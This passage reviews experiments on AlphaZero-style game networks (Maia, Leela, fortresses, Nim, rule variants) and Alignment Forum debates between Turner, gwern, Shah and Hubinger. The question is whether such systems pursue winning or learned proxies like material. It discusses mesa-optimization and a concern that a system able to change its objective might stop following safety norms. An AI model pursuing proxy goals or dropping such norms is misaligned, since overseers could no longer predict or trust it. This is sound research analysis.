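To find out whether the value features affect anything besides the value output, researchers would have to alter them and measure both which moves the network chooses and how much chess knowledge it retains. Experiments on the Maia networks, which predict human moves and take the player's rating as an input, show that a network's chess knowledge can be measured separately from its use of that knowledge.

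Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off Maia-3's attention heads one at a time and calculated the average layer of the heads that affected a move. Raising the skill rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks (attacks on the king and queen at once) and about 0.5 layers deeper for forks by other pieces. The parameters stayed the same, so one network can use different layers for the same move. Litman did not measure whether the chess concepts represented in the network also changed.

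*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. The share of best moves rose from 14.4% below a rating of 1200 to 89.4% between 1800 and 1999, while probes for 172 chess concepts stayed at about 96% accuracy. Amplifying sparse features linked to the relevant concept raised the share below 1200 to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. Average probe accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

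Maia-2 predicts a human move at every rating setting, so the rating is not a goal. But the same procedure would work on BT4. Researchers could suppress the high-value feature in won positions, add it in lost ones, and do the reverse with the low-value feature. They would record the value output and move probabilities, repeat the concept probes on the altered activations, and compare the results with those for random features of similar size.

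| Result of the edit | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The value changes but the moves do not | The features serve only the value head |
| The moves become safer or riskier but remain sound | The features adjust style to the state of the game |
| The network prefers losing moves of many kinds, and the probes still work | The features are part of a separate goal |
| The moves become incoherent or the probes fail | The goal and the knowledge are entangled, or the edit was too crude |

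An edit in layer 14 comes too late to affect most of the network's calculations, so a negative result there would not rule out a goal in earlier layers. The edit would also miss estimates attached to individual moves. To find those, researchers could run the value head on the position after every legal move. They could then check the squares where each move starts or ends for features that track these values, whether the move mates, wins a pawn or saves a draw. Reversing such features would be close to reversing r in the forecaster. BT4's weights and Lin and colleagues' code are public, so outside researchers could run both versions.

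## Positions and rules where chess knowledge and the result disagree

Researchers can separate a network's chess knowledge from its estimate of the result by choosing positions where the usual signs of advantage suggest the wrong result, or by changing the rules that decide who wins. They could also edit the estimate inside the network and check whether the chess knowledge remains, but nobody has done this yet.

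A wrong move in such a test shows a different goal only if the network correctly predicted the move's result, so that prediction matters as much as the move.

### Agents whose two outputs contradict each other

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained agents with AlphaZero's method on tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four. All three games are solved, so the researchers could compare the value head's output with the true result. The loss function and search are AlphaZero's, but the networks have two or four residual blocks instead of 20, and the search runs 25 or 50 simulations per move instead of 800.

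In tic-tac-toe, the agent with search quickly learned to play optimally, but its value head was much less reliable. Grupen and colleagues measured the value head's squared error in every legal position. The maximum is 4, which is the error when the value head scores a certain win as a certain loss. Their figures imply that the error exceeded 3 in about 4% of positions. The largest errors came in positions that the agent had rarely or never reached in training, since two good players avoid most legal positions.

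In one example, the policy head picks the winning move while the value head predicts a loss. If both heads relied on a shared estimate of the result, they should usually fail together, as Leela's do in the forgotten puzzles. The policy head probably detects two of the agent's marks in line with an empty cell, which doesn't require estimating who is winning. The example is evidence against a shared estimate in this small network, at least in that position. It does not suggest a goal other than winning, because the agent makes the winning move.

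To measure such contradictions across many positions, the researchers turned the values into move probabilities:

π_v(a) = e^v(a) / Σ e^v(b)

where v(a) is the value of the position after move a, from the mover's side, and the sum runs over all legal moves. They then computed how far the agent's usual move probabilities, π_p, differ from these:

D = Σ π_p(a) · ln(π_p(a) / π_v(a))

D can be high without any contradiction, although a higher D is supposed to mean a stronger one. Suppose one of nine legal moves wins, the other eight lose, and both heads are perfect. Because values only range from −1 to 1, π_v gives the winning move a probability of just 0.48, and D is 0.73. If there are five legal moves, all of them win, and the agent always plays the same one, D is 1.61. D also does not cleanly compare the two heads, because π_p comes from the search.

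Grupen and colleagues also trained an agent from random starting positions, which exposed it to the whole game. It made almost no large value errors, yet its D was higher than the ordinary agent's. They conclude that accurate values can still be inconsistent with the policy. But a decisive policy alongside accurate values would produce the same result.

The proposed remedy, VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. For some self-play moves, the agent ignores the search and samples from π_v, so it has to act on its own value estimates. Training also adds, for each position, the rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy whose estimate from the value head differs most from the original's.

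To test the remedy on the larger games, the researchers had the ordinary agent play 100,000 games against itself, choosing the moves it considered worst. They collected the endgame positions where its squared value error was above 1.

| Game | Positions found | Average squared error, before and after the remedy | D, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63, 1.20 | 1.41, 0.33 |
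| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36, 1.29 | 0.98, 0.43 |

The researchers chose these positions because the ordinary agent made mistakes in them, so the table does not show how often it errs. The improvement shows that training can bring the two outputs closer together, which AlphaZero's loss function does not require. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which covers the same work, adds that without search the ordinary agent's policy was weaker than the remedied one. Even the remedied policy was not optimal without search, so the optimal play came from the agent with search.

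### A 29-point lead that cannot win

A fortress is a position that a player with much less material can hold because the opponent cannot break through. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested AlphaZero on 53 fortresses and similar positions. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, retrained AlphaZero itself, so this is the closest test of misleading positions to the original system.

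The best-known position in the set is by the physicist Roger Penrose. White is to move and has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5. By conventional piece values, Black leads 33 points to 4.

Black cannot use this lead. The queen, the rooks and all five pawns have no legal moves, because Black's own pieces and White's pawns block them. The king's only empty neighbouring square is b7, which White's pawn on c6 guards. Only the three bishops can move, and they are confined to dark squares, while White's king and pawns stand on light ones. White can therefore keep moving the king between light squares until the game is drawn by repetition or the 50-move rule.

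White has seven legal moves. The four king moves to light squares all draw, and the other three lose. Two of the losing moves gain material by capturing a rook, but either capture opens the wall of pawns and frees Black's pieces.

Zahavy and colleagues tested a version of AlphaZero with a lighter training schedule on this position. The policy head gave all the legal moves about the same probability, and the search predicted that White would lose. But they report that the value head alone predicted a win for White, which is strange given that White is 29 points behind in material. The raw values might be from Black's point of view, since Black moves next, but the values reported for a retrained version don't fit that explanation. If the report is right, the value head was simply unreliable in a position unlike those it had trained on, rather than overrating material.

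In the full set, a system passes a position if its value after search is within 0.25 of the true result, where a loss is 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1. Most of the positions are draws, so a program that valued every position at 0.5 would score well. The score measures whether the system evaluates the position correctly, not whether it finds the right move.

| Version of AlphaZero | Positions evaluated correctly |
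|---|---|
| Full training, 100 million simulations | 45.3% |
| Lighter training, 1 million simulations | 3.6% |
| Lighter training, some games started from the test positions | 96.2% |
| The same, started from 36 positions and tested on the other 17 | 88.2% |
| The same, tested only on Penrose's position and its variants, with none of them in training | 11.8% |

For comparison, Stockfish 8 got 32.2% right with 20 minutes per move, and Crystal, a Stockfish variant with code for detecting fortresses, got 58.5%.

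In the last three rows, half of all self-play games began from positions in the puzzle sets. The system learned from the results of its own games, without being given the solutions, and this corrected nearly every evaluation.

That success is consistent with two causes of the original failure, because training on results would correct both a network that did not recognise fortresses and one that valued material for its own sake. The wrong values after search are better evidence of the cause, and they show missing knowledge. A system that predicts a loss whatever it plays has no basis for preferring one move to another, even if it chooses moves only by their expected result.

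The last two rows also suggest that AlphaZero learned to recognise particular walls of pawns, but learned much less of the general principle that a lead is worth nothing if the stronger side cannot make progress. The 17 positions in the 88.2% test were variants of ones in training, while the wall in the 11.8% test was new.

### Rules that change what counts as a win

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* compares classical chess with nine variants, each with its own network trained from scratch for a million steps. One variant changes the goal by making stalemate a win for the player who forces it, instead of a draw. In a stalemate, the player to move is not in check but has no legal move.

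The researchers estimated piece values for each variant from the results of 10,000 fast games, using the same formula as the value regression on AlphaZero.

| Rules | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate wins | 1 | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| No castling | 1 | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |

When stalemate counts as a win, every other piece loses value relative to a pawn, and the rook loses the most, about 15%. This makes sense because an extra pawn wins more endgames when the defender can't escape by stalemate. But banning castling also lowers the rook's value, by 11%, without changing the goal of the game. The researchers give no margins of error, so the changed goal may account for little of the difference.

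The policy heads differ even less in their opening moves. Divergence here measures how poorly one network's probabilities predict the other's moves. Over the first ten moves by each side, the stalemate variant diverges from classical chess by about 2.5 nats, while the other variants diverge by between 5.2 and 24.2. Some of the 2.5 may be due to chance, since McGrath and colleagues' four networks disagreed about the Ruy Lopez under identical rules. Kramnik, who assessed the games, found that the rule change matters mainly in certain endgames, because a defender can almost always hold without relying on stalemate.

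Changing the goal therefore alters chess knowledge mostly where the new rule often decides the game. This comparison concerns how goals shape knowledge during training, and it cannot show whether a single network represents its goal separately from its chess knowledge, because each set of rules had its own network. To test that, researchers could take the trained classical network, change the score for stalemate, and retrain it briefly. If the goal were separate, the network's evaluation of the affected endgames should change quickly, while probes for material and king safety should work as before.

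The games provide more direct evidence about the full system. In the variant where stalemate counts as a win, 37.2% of decisive games ended in stalemate, partly because AlphaZero often chose it when it could also have given mate. It showed no preference for mate. In a variant where players may capture their own pieces, AlphaZero did so in 52.5% of games. About 1% of these captures removed its own queen, mostly unnecessarily in positions it was already winning.

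A program that maximises the expected result gains almost nothing by keeping the queen, because the value stays close to 1 with or without it, whereas a program that maximised material for its own sake would keep it. These games support the view that v works as an estimate of the result once a win is near. AlphaZero played them with search, at one second per move, so they do not show which moves the policy head alone would rank highest.

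Zahavy and colleagues did build a network that serves more than one goal. It represents a team of ten players, and an extra input tells it which one is playing. A third head predicts a second reward, which a player earns by reaching positions that differ from its teammates' positions. The search then uses

λ · v + (1 − λ) · v_d

where v is the usual value, v_d is the expected second reward and λ sets the balance. For one player λ is 1, so only the result counts. All ten players were stronger than the ordinary AlphaZero, by 21 to 30 Elo points, so the same shared blocks can support play for either mixture.

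In this system, changing λ changes what the search optimizes without changing any network parameters. The researchers did this after training to switch off the second reward, and the team then gained less from having several players. But the goals can be separated because the designers gave each its own head and combined them with a formula. The ordinary network was not built with this division, and the experiment does not show whether it learned one.

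### Shuffled starting positions

Chess960 keeps the rules and goal of chess but shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Memorised openings become useless, but ideas such as control of the centre still apply. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* used it to test the 270-million-parameter transformer whose deeper layers represent human concepts less accurately than its earlier layers. This model is the least like AlphaZero of the systems in these tests, because it learned by predicting Stockfish's evaluations rather than by self-play and uses no search.

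The researchers collected 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts, with labels from players rated above 2200. They fitted probes to about 1,500 positions from ordinary chess and tested the probes on both ordinary and Chess960 positions.

| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.6% | 75.8% |
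| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

These figures are for the most accurate of three kinds of probe. The researchers describe a drop of 10% to 20% and conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns. In the table, the average drop is about eight percentage points, and only two concepts drop by more than ten.

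The probes may be partly responsible for their failures on Chess960. A probe fitted to ordinary positions can pick up accidental features of those positions, such as where the rooks usually stand, and fail when the rooks are elsewhere. Probes fitted and tested only on Chess960 averaged 72%, but they had far fewer examples to learn from. The model's play is clearer evidence of missing knowledge, since its rating falls from about 2750 in ordinary chess to near amateur level in Chess960.

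Neither result is evidence about the model's goal. The six concepts are not misleading in Chess960, and the researchers did not compare the model's predicted results with its choice of move. A player who wants only to win would also play worse without the patterns they know.

### Nim, where no rule of thumb works

Chess positions have many features that roughly indicate to a learner who is winning. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, studied Nim, which has almost none. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. You can find the winner by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win by making all the counts even.

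Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary. From left to right, the columns contain one, two, two and five 1s. The first and last counts are odd, and removing the whole heap of 9 makes every count even, so that move wins.

Parity, which is whether a count is odd or even, is hard to learn gradually. Zhou and Riis point out that if even a small part of a Nim position is hidden, the rest can give no information about who is winning. In chess, seeing half the board usually still gives some indication of who is winning.

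They trained agents with AlphaZero's loss function and search on games with five, six and seven heaps. They used a small recurrent network that reads the heaps in sequence, and ran 50 to 100 search simulations per move. The training procedure is close to AlphaZero's, but the network and the game are not.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value head picks the right winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% |
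| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50%, the same as guessing |

The policy head also got worse as the game got larger, and with seven heaps it chose the best move barely more often than chance. From the starting position, it gave every move about the same probability, and the value head rated every outcome as even. Zhou and Riis report that more than four million simulations did not find any of the three winning moves. One of the moves they list, taking seven from the heap of nine, does not win (taking three does), but the search did miss the other two.

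Two control experiments help locate the problem. When Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap network with a table that stores each position separately, the policy became about twice as accurate, so the training loop itself can find good moves in Nim. They then went back to the original type of network and changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy under these rules is to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training.

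The training target was equally clear in both games, but the network could improve through partial knowledge in only one of them. The failure on seven heaps therefore came from missing knowledge. It also shows that a clear training target does not give the network a useful notion of winning unless the network can learn what leads to a win.

Zhou and Riis attribute the difficulty mainly to what neural networks can represent. The results in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) point more to the training signal. They studied Connect Four and Chomp, a game with the same underlying theory as Nim. Standard AlphaZero played both strongly but not perfectly. When they added correct moves from a solver to the policy head's training, play became perfect in Chomp and nearly perfect in Connect Four. On those boards, at least, the network could represent the winning moves but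 had not learned them through self-play.

### Moves that the network's own values reject

In a few of Zhou and Riis's positions, the network chose a losing move even though its value head rated the resulting position as lost. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the last heap. The policy head gave taking eight a probability of 97.4%, while the value head rated the position after that move at −0.99, an almost certain loss. The agent may have carried over a preference from the starting position, where taking all nine wins.

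Search did not correct the mistake. Based on the reported share of visits, the winning move received one visit in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine in four million. The value head probably misjudged the position after the winning move too, so the agent evaluated its preferred move as bad without identifying the winning one.

Zhou and Riis found a similar contradiction in chess using an older Leela network with 30 residual blocks, which is much closer to AlphaZero's design than the transformer used for the forgotten puzzles. In one position, they arranged the pawns so that the pawn moves imitate a small game of Nim. In another, a queen sacrifice forces mate in two. The last column gives the value head's estimate after each move.

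| Position | Move | Policy head's probability | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nim-like pawns | Pawn to a4, loses | 50.4% | 18.4% |
| Nim-like pawns | Pawn to c4, wins | 20.7% | 90.3% |
| Mate in two | Knight to f7 | 60.7% | 36.2% |
| Mate in two | Queen to g8, forces mate | 16.0% | 79.4% |

In both positions, trying each move and comparing the value head's evaluations would have identified the correct move. Search does roughly this, and it found the winning pawn move after three positions and the mate after 15.

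These failures come closest, of all those in these tests, to showing a different goal, because the network's own estimates favour the move it ranks lower. But, as with Leela's overruled mates, those estimates come from separate passes on the positions after each move, and the policy head may not have that information when it ranks the moves. To establish a different goal, researchers would have to find the correct estimate for each move inside the single pass that ranks them, and show that the network still ranks the losing move first.

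## Whether winning is AlphaZero's goal

The failures in Nim, fortresses and Leela's puzzles could mean that AlphaZero pursues winning with incomplete knowledge, or that it pursues things that went along with winning in its training games, such as capturing pieces. AI safety researchers have argued about this mainly in comments on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked discussion sites. They often argue about different things, because some claims are about the network and others are about the full system with as much search as it needs.

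### Turner and gwern

AlphaZero learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and receives a number called a reward. AlphaZero's reward was the result of the game. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, rejects the view, often stated by researchers, that such training produces a system that tries to maximise reward. Turner argues that in most modern methods, reward only controls how strongly each experience changes the parameters, and that what the trained system pursues is a separate question.

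An earlier essay by Turner, *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably chooses getting a reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting a reward. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to methods that learn without planning ahead. AlphaZero plans ahead by searching with the coded rules of chess, so the essay does not directly cover it.

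In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, the pseudonymous writer gwern mocked the idea that planning systems like AlphaZero are an exception that can be ignored. Turner replied that the claim holds for AlphaZero too, because training an evaluator on a reward and then searching with its estimates does not make the combined system pursue the reward. The system might instead pursue something that accompanied reward in the past, "like winning or capturing pieces or something stranger".

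Turner counts winning among these correlates, so the claim is compatible with AlphaZero pursuing victory. In ordinary chess, reward and victory coincide. They would differ only if, for example, a programming error gave +1 to the player who was checkmated. The alternative goal that matters in ordinary chess is capturing pieces.

Gwern answered that a long enough search corrects the evaluator. As the search tree grows, it approaches the complete game tree, in which the coded rules score every ending, and the evaluator's errors gradually stop affecting the choice of move. If capturing a piece loses the game, the search will eventually reach that loss, and AlphaZero will choose a different move. In gwern's view, the network is only a cache, a store of earlier results that saves the search from repeating work, and adding a cache to a calculation does not change what it calculates.

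### A mate that the search has to discover

A small invented game tree shows where each of them is right. White can capture a pawn or sacrifice the queen. If White sacrifices the queen, Black's only legal reply is to take it, and White then checkmates. The value head evaluates positions by material. From White's point of view, it returns 0.3 after the pawn capture and in every later position on that branch, −0.6 after the sacrifice, and −0.8 after Black takes the queen. The policy head gives the pawn capture a probability of 0.9 and the sacrifice 0.1.

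Without search, AlphaZero captures the pawn. With search, each simulation picks the move with the higher Q + k · p · √N / (1 + n), the formula described earlier. In this example, k is 1 and an untried move starts with an average value Q of 0.

The search first tries the sacrifice in simulation 25 and receives a score of −0.6. It returns to the sacrifice in simulation 361, reaches Black's reply, and receives −0.8. Simulation 955 reaches the mate and receives +1, which comes from the coded rules, not the value head.

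| Simulations | Visits to the pawn capture | Visits to the sacrifice | Average value of the sacrifice | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 | 1 | −0.60 | Pawn capture |
| 800 | 798 | 2 | −0.70 | Pawn capture |
| 1,000 | 952 | 48 | 0.93 | Pawn capture |
| 2,000 | 952 | 1,048 | 1.00 | Sacrifice |

At 1,000 simulations, the sacrifice already has a much higher average value, but AlphaZero would still take the pawn because it plays the most visited move. The sacrifice overtakes the pawn capture in visits after 1,905 simulations.

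The value head stays the same throughout, and the choice changes because the search reaches a position that the rules can score. If the rules scored finished games by the material left on the board, AlphaZero would still capture the pawn after extra simulations. So how its choices change as the search grows is evidence of what the full system is optimising, and they move towards winning.

How long this takes depends on the network. To return to a move it has tried n times, the search needs roughly

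N ≈ ((1 + n) · d / p)²

simulations, where d is the gap between that move's average value and the best move's. For the third visit to the sacrifice this gives about 900, close to the actual figure. If the mate came one move later, the search would reach it only in simulation 2,847. If the policy head gave the sacrifice a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.1, the search would find the mate in simulation 67 and play the sacrifice after 129.

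### Unlimited search, 800 simulations and none

With unlimited search, gwern is right. The term √N grows without limit, so the search eventually tries every legal move with a probability p above zero. A move worth d less than the best one receives about p√N/d visits, so its share of the total shrinks towards zero. With p = 0.1 and d = 0.5, that is 200 visits in a million. The rules of chess end every game, so the tree is finite, and the averages approach the true results whatever the value head returned.

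No computer gets near this limit in most positions. *Truth From Zero?* considers how often AlphaZero's network and search together would find the full truth about a position, and cites endgame tables, which list the exact result of every position with few pieces. Some wins in these tables take more than 500 moves when the 50-move rule is ignored, and programs without the tables would miss many of the required moves. AlphaZero correctly evaluated fewer than half of Zahavy and colleagues' fortress positions, even with 100 million simulations.

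At 800 simulations per move, AlphaZero's setting for self-play, the search still relies on the value head's estimate wherever a simulation stops before the end of the game. In the invented tree, none of the 800 simulations reaches the end. An observer would see AlphaZero choose a pawn over a forced mate. Turner's account allows for this choice, but a mistaken forecast explains it equally well.

With no search, the policy head ranks the moves by itself, and the convergence argument does not apply to it.

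### Is the network a cache?

An exact cache changes only how fast an answer is found. Endgame tables are exact caches that store results without representing material or king safety. AlphaZero's network cannot store a result for every chess position, so it has to estimate, and its estimates affect the answer as well as the speed. In the invented tree, raising the sacrifice's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 changes the move AlphaZero plays after 800 simulations.

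The value head also estimates something different from what an unlimited search would compute. It learned from the results of self-play, which depend on how well the players defend. If a position is drawn with perfect play but the defender usually lost it in self-play, its correct training value is above 0 for the attacker, whereas an unlimited search would return exactly 0.

Gwern adds that training fixes the network's errors over time and that the value estimates come from the reward in the first place, so "the dog wags the tail, sooner or later". The second point is about where the estimates came from, and a rule of thumb learned from game results can still be a rule about material.

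More training may not correct an error either. After 800 simulations in the tree, the sacrifice has 2 visits, or 0.25%, and the policy head is trained to match these visit shares. Training on this position would push the sacrifice's probability down from 10%, making the mate harder to find. If the probability had started at 40%, the sacrifice would have received 736 visits, and training would have pushed its probability up toward 92%. AlphaZero adds random exploration to its self-play partly to escape such traps, and losing games to better moves also corrects the value head, but the Nim agents stayed in this kind of trap.

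Gwern also cites the behaviour of programs of this type, which are known for giving up pieces or territory when they are ahead, if that makes the win safer, and for taking big risks when they are behind. Gwern attributes this to the search, which passes back only wins and losses, not the margin. This behaviour is good evidence against a goal of collecting material, but weaker evidence for the convergence argument, because a value head trained on results would produce the same behaviour in a search that never reached the end of a game.

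### How much of the work the search does

Another commenter on Turner's post takes a middle position based on two kinds of optimisation. Direct optimisation works out the best answer for each case from scratch, while amortised optimisation learns from many past answers and then responds immediately. Programs like AlphaZero combine the two, with a search that optimises directly and a network that learns from the search's answers.

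Turner accepts the distinction and proposes a test. A planning system is "reward-driven" if it performs well and most of its optimisation comes from the direct part, not from the evaluator. Turner thinks AlphaZero is not reward-driven, because it was still extremely good without search.

Nobody in the exchange measures how much the network and the search each contribute, and different measures would give different answers. In a separate discussion, Hubinger believed that the network alone plays at about the level of an International Master, the title below grandmaster, which is strong but not superhuman. If that leaves it 1,000 Elo points behind the full system, then search adds a great deal by this measure, because the network alone would score only about 3 points in 1,000 games against the full system.

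But most of the search's contribution may come from looking ahead with the value head's estimates, without reaching a finished game. Leela's forgotten puzzles suggest this, because a search of 800 positions solves nearly all of them, though fewer than half of their solutions end in checkmate. The value head's estimates probably guided the search to the solutions without a mate. Turner's concession covers only search "on direct reward signal", so it excludes strength gained from searching with learned estimates.

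Leela is open source, so researchers could measure how much the results of finished games reached in search directly affect its play. They could count how many simulations in each search end in a finished game, then replace those scores with the value head's estimate for the position just before the end and see how much strength the engine loses. The loss would probably be small in openings and large near mate. If so, a single figure for the whole game would be misleading.

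### "Two clean parts"

In an older exchange, readers of the work by Hubinger and colleagues on mesa-optimizers discussed what a trained system contains when no programmer supplies the search. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that heuristics alone can reach any level of performance. Shah suspected that even if AlphaZero's network did something like a tree search, a larger network with the same training would not.

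Another participant replied with a game designed to defeat heuristics. The players take turns adding A or B to a string of text, and after each turn a hash function, SHA-256, scrambles the string into an apparently random one. The first player wins if the final string, after ten turns, begins with a 1 in binary. A search needs to check only 1,024 endings, but no pattern in the string indicates who is winning. Shah answered that the claim was about realistic tasks, but could not define them, and later became less sure that a network could not learn some version of the game. Heuristics work much better in chess, where material and king safety indicate who is winning.

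Shah's larger point was that training may produce systems whose broad abilities carry over to new situations, but which do not consist of "two clean parts", an objective and the capabilities that serve it. Such a system would have no single obvious objective in unfamiliar situations. Shah thought this undercut Hubinger and colleagues' account of mesa-optimization.

Suppose the adder and the forecaster from earlier both have to learn that extra material is worthless behind a locked wall of pawns. When the forecaster corrects its estimate of the result, all its choices of move change too. In the adder, training can correct the value output without changing the points it gives to moves. The adder would then correctly evaluate the position as a draw but keep capturing pieces, even though the extra material cannot help. An observer could describe its goal equally well as winning or as gaining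 material.

AlphaZero's response to Penrose's fortress is somewhat like this, since the value head and the search predicted opposite results. But a system with one clear goal and poor knowledge could also produce conflicting estimates.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI safety, asked Shah for an example of a system without cleanly separated parts. Shah gave people as an example, since most have no fixed idea of their ultimate goal. Someone who wants a family may later decide to devote their life to public service instead. Hubinger and colleagues use people as an example of the opposite, describing them as mesa-optimizers whose objectives differ from the one evolution selected for. Since people can be used to support either view, their example tells us little about what a chess network contains.

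Dai also asked whether a mixed system would be more efficient than a cleanly divided one. If not, developers could perhaps use transparency tools to force the division. Shah suspected that a mixed system would be more efficient, mostly because people and animals do not seem to have the division, but was unsure. Dai worried that a system that can change its objective might also stop following the norms that kept it safe. Shah did not claim otherwise. Shah's aim was to forecast what training produces, and such systems could turn out to be more or less dangerous.

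Hubinger and colleagues concede part of Shah's point in a footnote. They assume that internal search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but write that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. They also distinguish a system's internal objective from its behavioral objective, which a perfect observer would infer from its actions. The two can differ for the full AlphaZero system. Its search always selects for the expected result, but an observer who saw it take the pawn at 800 simulations in the invented tree would infer a different objective.

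### Does the network search when it has a search attached?

Hubinger was unsure whether AlphaZero's network optimises by itself, but suspected that it does some search internally and would have to do more to match the full system without outside help. On this view, a player can get very good with heuristics, and optimisation adds to them by degrees.

Others doubt that the network searches at all. They argue that the full system already has a planner, so training does little to encourage a second one inside the network, and that a residual network may be unable to run one. The second argument has some merit, since AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks, each used once per evaluation, and so cannot keep extending a line of play as the external search does.

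The first reason does not account for the loss function, which trains the policy head to predict the outcome of an 800-simulation search. Any internal calculation that improves the prediction lowers the loss. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the training search gave the solution 93.1% of its visits on average, while the network gave it a probability of 16.9%. If these averages came from a single position, the solution would contribute −0.931 × ln 0.169, or about 1.66, to the loss. A network that calculated the line and matched the search would reduce this to 0.07. So although the network doesn't need to calculate during play when a search is attached, training it to predict the search rewards calculation. The reward is weak if such positions seldom occur in self-play, as Sandmann and colleagues think.

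Later experiments support Hubinger's "some" rather than none, at least for look-ahead, because they show that Leela's network uses information about moves further ahead to choose its next one. They do not show that the network searches in the sense Hubinger and colleagues define, which requires comparing options by an objective.

Dai's description of a child learning logic puzzles suggests why the boundary may be blurred. The child began with trial and error, taking back moves that failed, then recognised solutions earlier and earlier, sometimes at first sight. When the puzzles became harder, the child went back to trial and error. AlphaZero's training loop also turns search into recognition, but after training, only the outside search can return to trial and error when the network's patterns do not cover a position.

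### What remains in dispute

Turner and gwern agree about more than their tone suggests, once the full system is distinguished from the network. Turner accepts that a system whose optimisation came mostly from searching on the reward itself would have the reward as its target, and gwern accepts that the network misjudges positions. Neither disputes how the search works. For the full system at ordinary settings, the remaining question is partly one of wording, namely whether a system has winning as its goal if it uses the exact result where its search reaches the end of the game and a learned estimate elsewhere.

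Part of the dispute is still factual. If Turner's concern is right, the learned estimates should err consistently towards some correlate of winning, such as material, and the full system should share that bias whenever its simulations stop before the end of the game. If the errors are scattered, it is fair to call the estimates an imperfect cache. Researchers could test this by comparing AlphaZero's choices at 800 simulations with its choices in the same positions after a far longer search, and checking whether the moves it dropped had mostly gained material, avoided threats or had nothing in common.

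gwern's argument leaves open whether winning is the goal of the network alone, because outside search cannot show what standard a single pass uses to rank moves. Shah's argument makes that standard harder to look for. If the network has no clean division, an estimate of the result might guide its moves in some types of position and rules of thumb in others. An experiment that found such an estimate guiding moves in middlegame attacks would then have to be repeated in quiet endgames, fortresses and positions unlike any in self-play before it could support a claim about the network's goal.
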